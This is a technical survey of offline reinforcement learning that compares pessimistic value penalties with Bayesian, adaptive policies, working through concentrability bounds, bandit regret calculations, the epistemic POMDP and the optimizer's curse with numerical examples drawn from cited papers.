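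$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*) - \hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

Optimisation error is zero or negative if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Intrinsic uncertainty comes from errors along the best policy's path, which depends on the environment and not on which rewards happened to enter the dataset. Spurious correlation comes from errors along the learned policy's path, which does depend on those rewards. Lucky rewards inflate an action's estimate and also make the policy more likely to choose that action. An action recorded once, with a high reward, can be chosen over one recorded a thousand times. The same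 selection bias makes the highest of ten noisy estimates too high on average.

A large enough penalty removes this part of the loss. Suppose a function Γ is, with high probability, at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step. If the algorithm subtracts Γ from each estimate, no estimate is too high, so the spurious correlation term cannot be positive. An estimate that was already too low by Γ is now too low by 2Γ. The only cost that remains is this underestimation along the best policy's path:

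$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

With finitely many states and actions and deterministic transitions, Γ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of records. Four times as many records of each step on the best path would halve the bound, and the algorithm doesn't need to be given that path. A million extra records elsewhere would change the bound only by a logarithmic factor.

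Jin and colleagues derive Γ for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in *d* known features. In this setting, Γ equals the posterior standard deviation from a Bayesian linear regression, multiplied by a factor that grows with *dH*. The pessimist and the Bayesian can therefore start from the same posterior, but the Bayesian uses its mean while the pessimist subtracts many standard deviations from that mean.

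Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) wrote in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that the only uncertainty function Γ then available for neural networks was the trivial one, which assigns the maximum possible error everywhere. Ensemble disagreement is more informative, but it isn't a proven upper bound on the error, so the theorem does not directly cover MOPO or SAC-N.

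### Coverage of one good policy

The bound shows where the data must be, and Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, turn that into a number. Let *d*^π(*s*, *a*) be the discounted share of its time that policy π spends on a state and action, and μ(*s*, *a*) the share of the dataset that records them. The single-policy concentrability of π is

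$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

*C*\* is this number for the best policy. It equals 1 when all the data came from an expert following the best policy, and is infinite when the dataset omits something the best policy does.

Suppose a learner driver's log divides its records equally among 500 combinations of street and turning, and the fastest route divides its time equally among ten of them. Each of the ten takes up 1/10 of the route's time and 1/500 of the log, so *C*\* is 50. A policy that circled a single corner forever would have a concentrability coefficient of 500. With the log of the courier who always drives the fastest route, *C*\* is 1, but the coefficient is infinite for any policy that leaves that route.

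Earlier theory typically required a limit on the largest coefficient over all policies, which the courier's log fails completely. Pessimism needs only *C*\* to be small. The proof for a single decision is short. Let *L*(*a*) be a lower confidence limit on the true mean reward *r*(*a*), let *a*\* be the best action, and let *â* be the action with the highest limit. If all the limits hold, then

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; r(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

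The loss is at most the amount by which pessimism underestimates the value of the best action, *a*\*, however little data there is on the other actions. The same argument bounds the loss relative to any other action. So if the dataset omits the best policy, the loss relative to the best policy it covers is still at most the underestimation of that policy's value.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, extend the comparison to function approximation. They bound the loss of plain value maximisation by the square root of the largest coefficient over all policies, and the loss of a pessimistic algorithm by the square root of a single policy's coefficient. The first bound can be much larger. In a tree where every action leads to a new branch, each complete path is a separate policy, and no dataset can cover them all well. With two actions and 20 steps,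 the largest coefficient is at least 2²⁰, about a million. Their theorem also assumes that the chosen class of functions can represent the relevant values, and its basic algorithm must search all policies for the one with the best worst case.

For environments with *S* states, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that pessimistic value iteration needs on the order of *SC*\*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) samples for a loss of ε, unless the data are almost purely expert. Their lower bound had a power of 3 where this has 5. Li, Shi and colleagues closed the gap in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). According to Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, they attained the best possible rate,

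$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms, with a penalty that depends on the observed variance of the next state's value. For 100 states, γ = 0.9, *C*\* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 million samples. The earlier bound gives 2 billion.

### A thousand samples against ten

These guarantees are reassuring if the data cover a good policy, but it may not be possible to tell from the dataset alone whether they do. For example, suppose a gambler must commit to one arm of a two-armed slot machine, where each pull pays 0 or 1. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm A with a mean of 0.50, and 10 pulls of arm B with a mean of 0.60.

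By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample mean of *n* such rewards exceeds the true mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) with probability at most δ. At δ = 5%, the margin is about 0.04 for A and 0.39 for B. Adding the same margins to the sample means gives upper limits on the true means.

| Rule | Arm A | Arm B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic: lower limit | 0.46 | 0.21 | A |
| Greedy: sample mean | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
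| Optimistic: upper limit | 0.54 | 0.99 | B |
| Bayesian: posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.500 | 0.583 | B |

The posterior mean for B is (6 + 1)/(10 + 2), because a uniform prior counts as one extra success and one extra failure. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a somewhat larger penalty because all the limits have to hold at once. With this penalty, the lower limits are about 0.45 and 0.13, and the choice is the same.

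The right choice depends on which arm has the higher true mean. If A pays 0.50 and B pays 0.60, the pessimist, who takes A, loses 0.10 per pull. If B pays only 0.30, the others, who take B, lose 0.20 per pull. Under the uniform prior, B has about a 72% chance of being the better arm, and choosing it gains 0.083 per pull on average. A different prior can reverse the choice. For example, a gambler whose earlier experience was equivalent to 20 pulls of each arm at a payout of 25% would estimate B at 0.37 and take A.

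The concentrability *C*\* is 1,010/1,000 = 1.01 if A is the best arm and 1,010/10 = 101 if B is. The guarantee for pessimism is therefore strong in the first case and very weak in the second. Assuming that *C*\* is small amounts to assuming that A is the best arm.

When that assumption is true, a greedy rule can fail badly. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a bandit (a one-decision problem) whose best arm always pays 0.5 and supplies nearly all the data, while each of the other arms pays 1 a quarter of the time and rarely appears. If ten such arms have one recorded pull each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. The greedy rule then picks that arm and earns 0.25 on average. A uniform prior would not help, because one success in one pull gives a posterior mean of two thirds, above the best arm's 0.5. They prove that for any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there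 is a bandit in which the best arm supplies over 90% of the data and the greedy rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. A pessimistic rule's loss shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

Pessimism isn't the best rule in that situation either. If the gambler knows that the best arm supplies more than half the data, he can take the arm with the most pulls. With 100 samples, 80% of them from the best arm, the bound on this rule's expected loss is about 2 in 10 billion. The bound for pessimism falls only as one over the square root of the sample size. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single setting of the pessimistic penalty achieves the best rate both in this case and when the best arm supplies a small share of the data. In one-step problems with two or more states, this conflict disappears, and pessimism matches the best possible rate for every value of *C*\*, up to logarithmic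 factors.

The two-armed machine also shows that pessimism about return and pessimism about regret can favour different arms. Pessimism about return favours A, which should earn at least about 0.46. Regret is the shortfall from the better arm. If both true means lie within the limits in the table, the regret from choosing A can reach 0.53 (when B pays 0.99), but the regret from choosing B is at most 0.33, so a cautious gambler who cares about regret prefers B. Choosing at random, with a 62% chance of B, gives the lowest worst-case regret, about 0.20. Jiang and Xie make the same point with two arms of equal worst-case regret, where choosing by coin toss halves that regret.

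### A tie in the worst case

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared the rules by worst-case regret. They fix the number of pulls *n*ᵢ for each of *k* arms and let the true means be anything between 0 and 1. Each rule picks the arm with the highest index,

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's sample mean. The rule is pessimistic for negative α, greedy for zero and optimistic for positive α.

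They first prove a limit on every possible algorithm. With the arms in order from fewest pulls to most, some set of true means causes an expected regret of at least

$$c\,\max_{m}\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\log m)}{n_m}}$$

for a universal constant *c*. Taking *m* = 1 gives *c*/√*n*_min, where *n*_min is the number of pulls of the least sampled arm. The logarithm matters when many arms have about equally few pulls. The scale for the machine above is 1/√10, or 0.32, and the thousand pulls of A hardly matter. Ten pulls can't settle whether B is slightly better or slightly worse than A, and for either choice there is a plausible world in which it is wrong. The proof itself uses a Bayesian device: the worst case is at least as bad as the average under any prior, so they pick a convenient prior and calculate the regret of the Bayes-optimal rule.

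All three rules reach this limit, up to a logarithmic factor. To see why, let *w* = √(2 log(*k*/δ)/*n*_min). With high probability, every sample mean is within *w* of its true mean. If α stays in the range used for confidence limits, it shifts each index by at most another *w*. Every index is then within 2*w* of the true mean, so the arm with the highest index is at most 4*w* worse than the best arm, whatever the sign of α.

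This is consistent with the failure of the greedy rule, because the two analyses cover different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm supplies at least a fraction 1/*C*\* of the data. Xiao and colleagues fix the number of pulls for each arm and let any arm be the best, including one with very few pulls. Pessimism protects against choosing a poorly sampled arm that looks good by chance, but it doesn't help when a poorly sampled arm really is good.

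The rules differ on individual problems. The pessimistic rule does well if some good arm has many pulls. The optimistic rule does well if there is a good arm and every worse arm has many pulls, because the data then rule out the bad choices. The greedy rule's bound is small only when both conditions hold. The pessimistic rule's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the other five have one pull each. The pessimistic rule's regret bound is then lower than the optimistic rule's in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms and unlimited data on one of them, it is lower in only 50% of cases.

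In simulations with 100 arms, the pessimistic rule won when the data came mostly from the best or tenth-best arm, and the optimistic rule won when the data mostly omitted the best arms. As the number of arms grew, the share of randomly generated problems on which the pessimistic rule won approached 100%. This result is probably the paper's most persuasive evidence for pessimism, but it is an argument about averages because it relies on a probability distribution over which arms the data cover.

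### No rule is best on every problem

An "instance-optimal" rule does nearly as well on each problem as any reasonable rule could. Such rules exist for online bandits, in an asymptotic sense. "Reasonable" has to exclude rules such as "always take arm 1", which is perfect whenever arm 1 is best, so Xiao and colleagues compare only with rules whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum. They prove that no instance-optimal rule exists in the batch setting.

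Their proof uses two mirror-image worlds, one in which arm 1 is better and one in which arm 2 is better by the same amount. A rule that leans slightly towards arm 1 makes very few mistakes in the world that suits it, and a rule that leans towards arm 2 makes very few in the other. Any single rule must do at least as badly in one of the worlds as a neutral rule does in both. The neutral rule's regret exceeds that of the suitably biased rule by a factor of at least

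$$\frac{n_{\min}}{n_{\min}+4}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b^2}{4} + \frac{b\sqrt{n_{\min}}}{4}\right)$$

where *b* measures how far the definition of "reasonable" lets a rule lean. For *b* = 1, the factor is about 15 with 100 pulls and about 3,500 with 1,000.

These ratios can be large even when the expected losses are tiny. With 100 pulls of each arm, the arms in the construction have means of 1 and 0, and the neutral rule picks the wrong one less than once in a trillion times. The theorem rules out a universal ranking of algorithms, but it doesn't show that a sensible rule will have a large loss in practice.

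Ranking the rules requires deciding which problems count most. Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the regret on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best arm's value, given which arm it is. For the two-armed machine, that difficulty is around 1/√1,000 = 0.03 if A is best and around 1/√10 = 0.32 if B is best, so a mistake counts ten times as much when A is best. Pessimism ranks best by this criterion. Its regret is at most twice the best arm's confidence margin, so the ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. For the greedy and optimistic rules, Xiao and colleagues construct sequences of datasets on which the ratio grows beyond any such limit.

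The lower bound of Jin and colleagues has a similar weighting. They show that for any algorithm there is a linear environment and a dataset for which the loss, divided by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, is at least a constant. Pessimism is optimal by that measure up to factors of the dimension and the horizon. But under both measures, an algorithm can have a large loss and still score well when the data contain little information about the best policy, and pessimism does badly in that case. Xiao and colleagues accordingly present their result as a characterisation of pessimism, which they say is beneficial when the dataset has enough information to predict the optimal value.

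*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, a 2025 paper, treats pessimism as the generic recipe for offline decisions and also justifies it on safety grounds. A pessimistic medical policy keeps to treatments with scientific evidence behind them. This safety argument is a reason to weigh harms more heavily than missed benefits, and it doesn't depend on any of these rates.

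### When a penalty is necessary

Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems usually resemble the ones on which greedy methods fail. They start from an asymmetry. To choose well, an algorithm needs only one good policy whose value it doesn't underestimate much, but it must avoid large overestimates for every policy. If *u*(π) is the uncertainty about a policy's value and α, between 0 and 1, is the degree of pessimism, their bound on the loss is

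$$\inf_{\pi}\Big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\sup_{\pi}u(\pi)$$

At α = 0, the last term is small only if there is little uncertainty about any policy, including terrible ones. At α = 1, the term vanishes. Raising α never makes the bound worse, because it adds the uncertainty of one policy and removes the same multiple of the largest uncertainty of any policy. The bound therefore does not support Buckman and colleagues' claim that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Support for moderate pessimism has to come from how algorithms perform on ordinary problems.

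The argument that ordinary problems are hard for greedy methods rests on the assumptions that bad policies far outnumber good ones and that the data leave most policies' values uncertain. Under these assumptions, a greedy method probably selects a policy whose value it overestimates, and that policy is probably bad. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which environments are likely, and a Bayesian could express the same belief in a prior.

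Their experiments support the argument with one exception. They trained on 500,000 steps from each of four simplified Atari games and varied the behaviour policy from near-optimal to random. The unpenalised method did well on exploratory data and poorly on near-optimal data, while the pessimistic method could imitate good behaviour and improve somewhat on exploratory behaviour. But on Freeway, at intermediate levels of exploration, the unpenalised method was nearly optimal and the pessimistic one barely beat imitation. The pessimistic method penalised departures from the behaviour policy. Buckman and colleagues prove that such a penalty, with a fixed coefficient, can prevent an algorithm from reaching the best policy even with infinite data, because the penalty doesn't shrink as uncertainty does.

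Recent work has looked for conditions that make a penalty unnecessary. Liu studies an objective common in fine-tuning language models: reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which often supplies the data as well. In one example, a main action leads to a permanently rewarding state 75% of the time, and each of many rare actions does so 50% of the time. There are so many rare actions that each appears about once in the data. Those that happened to succeed look perfect, and the unpenalised method puts at least half its probability on them. On average, it loses at least 9% of the maximum return, however large the dataset, provided the number of rare actions grows with it. On the same problems, the guaranteed upper bound on a pessimistic method's loss shrinks towards zero.

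This failure requires a small β. With a large β, the objective keeps the policy close to the reference, and so close to the data, which provides some of the protection that a penalty otherwise would. Liu reports that Hao, Jiang and Qiu proved a guarantee in 2026 for Q-learning without pessimism, but it is weaker by a factor of exp(*H*(*H* + 1)/β). For ten steps, that factor is about 60,000 at β = 10 but only 3 at β = 100. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is needed when β is large, and in one simulated family with large β, the unpenalised method lost less than both pessimistic versions. A learner that can sample any state and action does not need a penalty, because the unpenalised method then attains the best possible rate.

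### A choice made once

The guarantees for pessimism are worst-case and apply to policies that an algorithm fixes before deployment. In the bandit theorems, the learner picks one arm and cannot use the reward it then receives. The pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues produces a policy that depends only on the current state and the step number. Liu's definition of loss allows policies that use the history of the episode, but the hard problems used to prove the lower bound for fixed datasets have only one real decision, at the start, when there is no history to use.

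A gambler with hundreds of pulls ahead could try arm B for a while and return to A if B paid badly. Neither the pessimistic rule's lower limit of 0.21 for B nor the posterior mean of 0.583 accounts for this option, since both value B as if the gambler had to commit to it permanently. None of these theorems bounds what a policy could gain from such exploration. They also don't measure average return under a prior, which is the quantity Bayesian regret bounds address.

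## The case for maximising expected return over a posterior

In the Bayesian view, the gambler's option to try arm B first has value. Supporters of this view accept that a dataset is consistent with many environments, but they object to planning only for the worst one and to planning as if the policy could learn nothing after training.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the value of an action missing from the dataset is unknown, which is different from having evidence against the action. Later interaction can resolve the uncertainty, but only if the policy keeps some probability on the action. The policy also needs memory, so that it can adapt to what it has seen, and it must be able to correct itself when an uncertain action turns out badly. In their view, this need not conflict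 with safety, since an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse.

In their earlier paper, Ni and colleagues call the Bayesian objective neutral. It gives equally probable good and bad environments the same weight, whereas a pessimistic objective gives more weight to the bad ones and an optimistic objective gives more to the good ones.

### Learning as part of the decision problem

The formal idea is older than modern offline reinforcement learning. Duff's *Optimal Learning* (2002) set out computational procedures for the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a decision problem that includes the agent's own learning. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe it as follows. The agent does not know the environment's transition rule but has a prior over the possible rules. Its state is enlarged from *s* to the pair (*s*, *h*), where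 *h* is the history of states and actions so far. Bayes' rule turns the prior and *h* into a posterior, and averaging over that posterior gives a definite probability for each next state:

$$P^+(s' \mid s, h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid h)}\left[m(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

This replaces an MDP with unknown rules with a larger one whose rules are known, which the agent can in principle solve like any other. The solution needs no separate exploration bonus, because the expected return from pulling an unfamiliar arm already includes any gain from better decisions later.

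Exact solutions are infeasible for all but very simple problems because there are too many possible histories. With two actions and two possible outcomes per step, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps.

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, BAMCP, approximates the solution by searching a tree of possible futures. For each simulated future, it draws one environment from the current posterior and uses it from start to finish. The search still accounts for what the agent would learn along the way, because it averages results separately for each history, and environments that make a history likely supply more of the simulations that reach it. Suppose a bandit arm's success rate has a uniform prior. Among simulations in which the first pull succeeds, two thirds also succeed on the second, which matches the posterior mean after one success. BAMCP therefore avoids applying Bayes' rule at every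 branch of the tree.

With enough simulations, BAMCP's value estimates converge to within a chosen numerical precision of the Bayes-optimal policy's values. On a standard maze benchmark, it averaged a total reward of 965, against 818 for the best competing method. In these online problems, the agent started from a prior and learned by acting. An offline agent instead begins deployment with a posterior, obtained by updating the prior on the dataset.

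### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, applied this idea to agents that train on limited data and then face a test. They called the resulting problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the part it cannot see is which environment it is in. An episode goes like this:

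1. Chance draws one environment *m* from the posterior *P*(*m* | *D*) and keeps it for the whole episode. The agent does not learn which one it is.
2. The agent begins with a belief *b* equal to the posterior.
3. It chooses an action *a* using its current state *s* and belief *b*. The environment returns a reward *r* and a next state *s*′.
4. The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and returns to step 3.

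The update multiplies each environment's probability by how well that environment predicted what just happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$b'(m) \propto b(m)\, m(r, s' \mid s, a)$$

The best achievable value satisfies a Bellman equation in which the belief changes along with the state:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim b}\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,s') \sim m(s,a)}\left[r + \gamma V(s', b')\right]$$

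In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues proved that at least one policy that maximises the Bayesian objective depends only on the state *s* and the belief *b*. The agent can discard the rest of the history because the belief contains everything in that history that is relevant to future returns.

In the city example, the side street has an 80% probability of being clear, and it returns 10 if clear and 0 if blocked. Suppose the driver starts down it and the first block takes unusually long. Such a delay occurs 10% of the time on a clear street and 90% on a blocked one. The weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for clear and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for blocked, so the probability that the street is clear drops to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Carrying on now returns 3.1 on average, so if turning back returns 4, the driver should turn back. Without the delay, the probability rises to 97% and the driver should carry on.

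This plan has an expected return of 0.26 × 4 + 0.72 × 10 = 8.24, compared with 8 for committing to the side street. A static policy depends only on the driver's current corner, so it cannot turn back after a slow block and carry on after a fast one. If the first block revealed the truth for certain, the adaptive plan would have an expected return of 8.8.

The agent can learn during an episode because the environment is drawn only once per episode. If it were redrawn at every step, a delay on one block would be no evidence about the next. Ni and colleagues therefore use a single ensemble member throughout each rollout, whereas many model-based methods pick one at random at every step.

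The hidden variable represents the agent's ignorance. The real environment is a single, fully observed MDP. Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2021 that a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP nevertheless equals its expected return in deployment if the true environment is drawn from the prior and the dataset comes from that environment.

They also note that earlier Bayesian work mostly concerned exploration over a long period of online learning, whereas here only a single test episode counts. An agent with one episode should explore less than an agent with years ahead of it, because it has less time to use what it learns.

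### What a policy without memory gives up

Ghosh and colleagues (2021) use a guessing game to show how an agent can do worse without memory. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name the type. Each wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the episode continues until the agent gets it right. They trained a standard Q-learning agent on a fixed set of pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer forever. Versions that changed their answer after a mistake performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures.

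Suppose there are four possible labels, with posterior probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. An agent that tries them in order of probability needs 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) = 1.6 guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the most likely label never finishes in 30% of cases. The best policy for an agent without memory is to guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, which takes about 3.2 guesses on average. This does better than always guessing the most likely label because the agent eventually tries the others, but it wastes guesses on labels that have already proved wrong.

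The best policy under uncertainty can use actions that would be wrong in every possible environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A map shows where they are, but the robot may misread it. Looking through the windows of each enclosure works 95% of the time. A robot that read maps perfectly would never need the windows, whichever zoo it was in. But a robot that reads new maps correctly less than 95% of the time does better by looking through the windows.

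Ghosh and colleagues formalised these observations for offline reinforcement learning in Theorem 4.1 of their 2022 paper. They proved that the policy that maximises the Bayesian objective is in general adaptive, and that on some problems the best static policy does far worse than the adaptive one. The first result holds because the Bayesian objective equals expected return in a partially observable problem, the epistemic POMDP, and the best policies for such problems generally need memory.

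The second part uses a corridor with positions from −*n* to *n*. The agent starts at 0. At each step until it leaves, it moves one position left or right and receives an undiscounted reward of −1. The exit is at one end, but no trajectory in the dataset reached either end, so the posterior gives each end a probability of one half.

An adaptive agent walks right for *n* steps and, if it finds no exit, walks left for 2*n* steps. It takes *n* steps in one environment and 3*n* in the other, so its expected return is −2*n*. A static policy has the same probability of moving right every time it stands at a given position. If it always moves right, it never finds an exit on the left. To reach both ends it must move at random, which covers distance slowly because steps in opposite directions cancel. Ghosh and colleagues prove that every static policy has an expected return of at most −*n*²/2. For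 *n* = 100, that is −5,000 or worse, compared with −200 for the adaptive agent, and the ratio grows without limit as the corridor gets longer.

Pessimism would not help a static policy here, because the policy cannot remember which end it has visited. But the corridor example supports using memory more directly than it supports averaging over a posterior, since a worst-case planner with memory would also walk to one end and then, if necessary, to the other. Ghosh and colleagues designed the APE-V algorithm to approximate adaptive policies of this kind with an ensemble of Q-networks.

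### Why a correct posterior needs no penalty

Choosing the highest of several noisy value estimates tends to select one that is too high, a bias that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes the estimates at face value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods before choosing. A Bayesian agent also chooses the policy with the highest estimated return, but it makes this adjustment when it averages each policy's return over the posterior.

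The remedy works because two different properties go by similar descriptions. An estimate is unbiased if, for a given true value, it is right on average. A posterior mean is right on average in the other direction: given the data, the true value averages out to the posterior mean. Selecting the highest estimate spoils the first property but not the second. The choice of policy π̂ depends only on the dataset, and the posterior already takes the whole dataset into account, so the act of choosing provides no further information about the environment. For any π̂ computed from *D*, if *m*\* is the true environment,

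$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat\pi, m^*) \mid D\right] = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P(m \mid D)}\left[J(\hat\pi, m)\right]$$

This holds for the policy with the highest posterior value as much as for one picked in advance.

Suppose the true values of ten actions are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and the errors in their estimates are also normal with standard deviation 0.1. The highest raw estimate averages about 0.72. Half the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error, so each action's posterior mean is halfway between its estimate and 0.5. The highest posterior mean averages about 0.61, which is also the average true value of the action chosen.

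In this case all the estimates move by the same proportion and keep their order, so the adjustment changes the forecast but not the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose one action has an estimate of 0.65 with the same error as before, and another has an estimate of 1.0 with an error three times as large. Bayes' rule moves the noisier estimate nine tenths of the way to the prior mean of 0.5, which gives 0.55, and moves the other only to 0.575. The agent therefore rejects the action with little data behind its high estimate, much as a pessimist would. The prior and the noise determine the size of the correction, so there is no penalty coefficient to tune.

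*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an essay on Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that the guarantee fails if the assumed prior differs from the true one. If the ten actions are all worth 0.5, but the agent still believes that their values vary as above, the highest raw estimate averages 0.654 and the adjusted one 0.577, so half the bias remains. The effect of a wrong prior can be severe. In the bandit of Rashidinejad and colleagues, a uniform prior leads the agent to a poor arm after one lucky pull. An agent whose prior treated most untried arms as poor would not make that mistake.

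The guarantee holds only on average over the environments in the posterior, so the agent can still do poorly in a particular one. It also assumes that the agent computes expected returns correctly. A Q-network trained by bootstrapping can overestimate a policy's return even when the posterior is right, which is why Ni and colleagues needed another way to control value estimates in NEUBAY, their Bayesian algorithm.

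### One hundred pulls

A slot machine with two arms illustrates the value of adapting. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a published experiment. The known arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains no pulls of the other arm, so its payout rate has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The gambler has 100 pulls.

Always taking the known arm earns 50 on average. Always taking the unseen arm also earns 50 on average, because its expected payout under the prior is 0.5. Any static mixture of the two earns the same, so no static policy can beat 50 in expectation, however much risk it takes.

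Now suppose the gambler pulls the unseen arm ten times, keeps it after six or more successes, and otherwise switches to the known arm. Under a uniform prior, every number of successes from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11. After *k* successes, the posterior mean is (*k* + 1)/12. The expected total has three parts:

- The trial itself earns 10 × 0.5 = 5.
- In five of the eleven cases, the gambler keeps the unseen arm for the remaining 90 pulls. The posterior means are 7/12, 8/12, 9/12, 10/12 and 11/12, which sum to 3.75, so this part contributes 90 × 3.75/11, or about 30.7.
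- In the other six cases, the gambler switches to the known arm, which contributes 90 × 0.5 × 6/11, or about 24.5.

The total is about 60.2. A gambler who knew the better arm in advance would earn 62.5 on average, so the trial captures over 80% of the possible gain. The exact length of the trial matters little. A trial of three pulls, with two successes needed to keep the arm, gives 59.7, and one of 20 pulls gives 59.5. A trial of 50 pulls gives only 56.1, because it leaves the gambler too little time to use what was learned. The Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well as the best of these, because it can also give up early after a run of failures.

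These averages conceal large differences between environments. The next table gives the expected total for several true payouts of the unseen arm.

| True payout of unseen arm | Always known arm | Ten-pull trial | Better arm known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 67.3 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 | 99 |

The gambler loses at most 5 on average by trying the unseen arm, however bad it is, because they soon stop pulling it. A pessimist who avoids the arm gives up a possible gain of nearly 50 to avoid that loss. That may still be right if a single failed pull could do serious harm, but in this game a failed pull loses only the reward that the known arm would probably have given.

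The trial becomes less worthwhile as the known arm gets better. If the known arm pays 0.7, the gambler should keep the unseen arm only after eight or more successes, and the ten-pull trial earns 71.3 on average, compared with 70 without it. If the known arm pays 0.9, the gambler should keep the unseen arm only after ten successes, and the trial earns 86.1 on average, compared with 90 without it, so a Bayesian agent would not run it. Maximising expected return justifies exploration only when the expected gain from what the agent learns exceeds the expected loss from pulling the unseen arm.

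### The same bandit with learned models

Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models on a two-armed bandit, using 1,000 pulls of an arm that gave a reward half the time and no pulls of the other. The ensemble served as an approximate posterior, and its estimates for the unseen arm fell both above and below 0.5. Nobody had specified a prior for that arm, and the spread came from how the networks happened to extrapolate.

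The agent was a recurrent Q-network, which has a memory of earlier pulls and rewards. It trained on imagined episodes of 100 pulls. To add conservatism, Ni and colleagues subtracted λ*U*(*a*) from each imagined reward, where *U*(*a*) is the ensemble's disagreement about arm *a*. The agent was Bayesian when λ was zero and became more conservative as λ increased. They tested the agents on machines whose second arm gave an average reward of 0.01, 0.3, 0.55, 0.7 or 0.99, with 20 episodes for each.

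With no penalty, the agent learned to try the unseen arm briefly and then commit to whichever arm seemed better. Because of those early pulls, it earned slightly less reward than the conservative agents when the unseen arm was worse, but did clearly better than the heavily penalised agents when the unseen arm was better. With a large enough penalty, the agent chose the recorded arm every time, even on the machine where the unseen arm almost always gave a reward.

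Suppose the models' estimates for the unseen arm are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the standard deviation for the recorded arm is a tenth of that, about 0.03. If the penalty is λ times the standard deviation, then once λ exceeds roughly 1.9, the penalties differ by more than 0.5 per pull, and even an unseen arm that always paid would look worse than the recorded one. Memory does not help a penalised agent, because the penalty depends on the ensemble, which stays fixed during the imagined episode. The penalty is therefore as large after 50 successful pulls as before the first.

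The test machines suit the Bayesian agent. The five payouts average 0.51, and three are above 0.5, so the unseen arm is about as good as a uniform prior would predict. In many real settings, people have avoided an action because they had reason to think it was bad. A test on machines where the unseen arm usually paid 0.1 would have favoured the penalty, unless the Bayesian agent's prior reflected this.

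The agent in this experiment also knew that the second arm existed and could try it at once. In the city example, however, Ghosh and colleagues expect no improvement over the conservative driver if the dataset contains no trips on side streets, because the data then give the agent no alternative route to adapt towards. The agent can adapt only if its posterior includes at least one promising alternative, which can come from a few recorded trips or from the prior.

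### A gap in coverage that averaging can close

Ni and colleagues support the experiment with a theorem about coverage. For a policy π and a possible environment *m*, they compare how wrong *m* is in the places the policy would visit with how wrong it is in the places the dataset records:

$$C(\pi, m) = \frac{\text{mean squared error of } m \text{ where } \pi \text{ goes}}{\text{mean squared error of } m \text{ on the dataset}}$$

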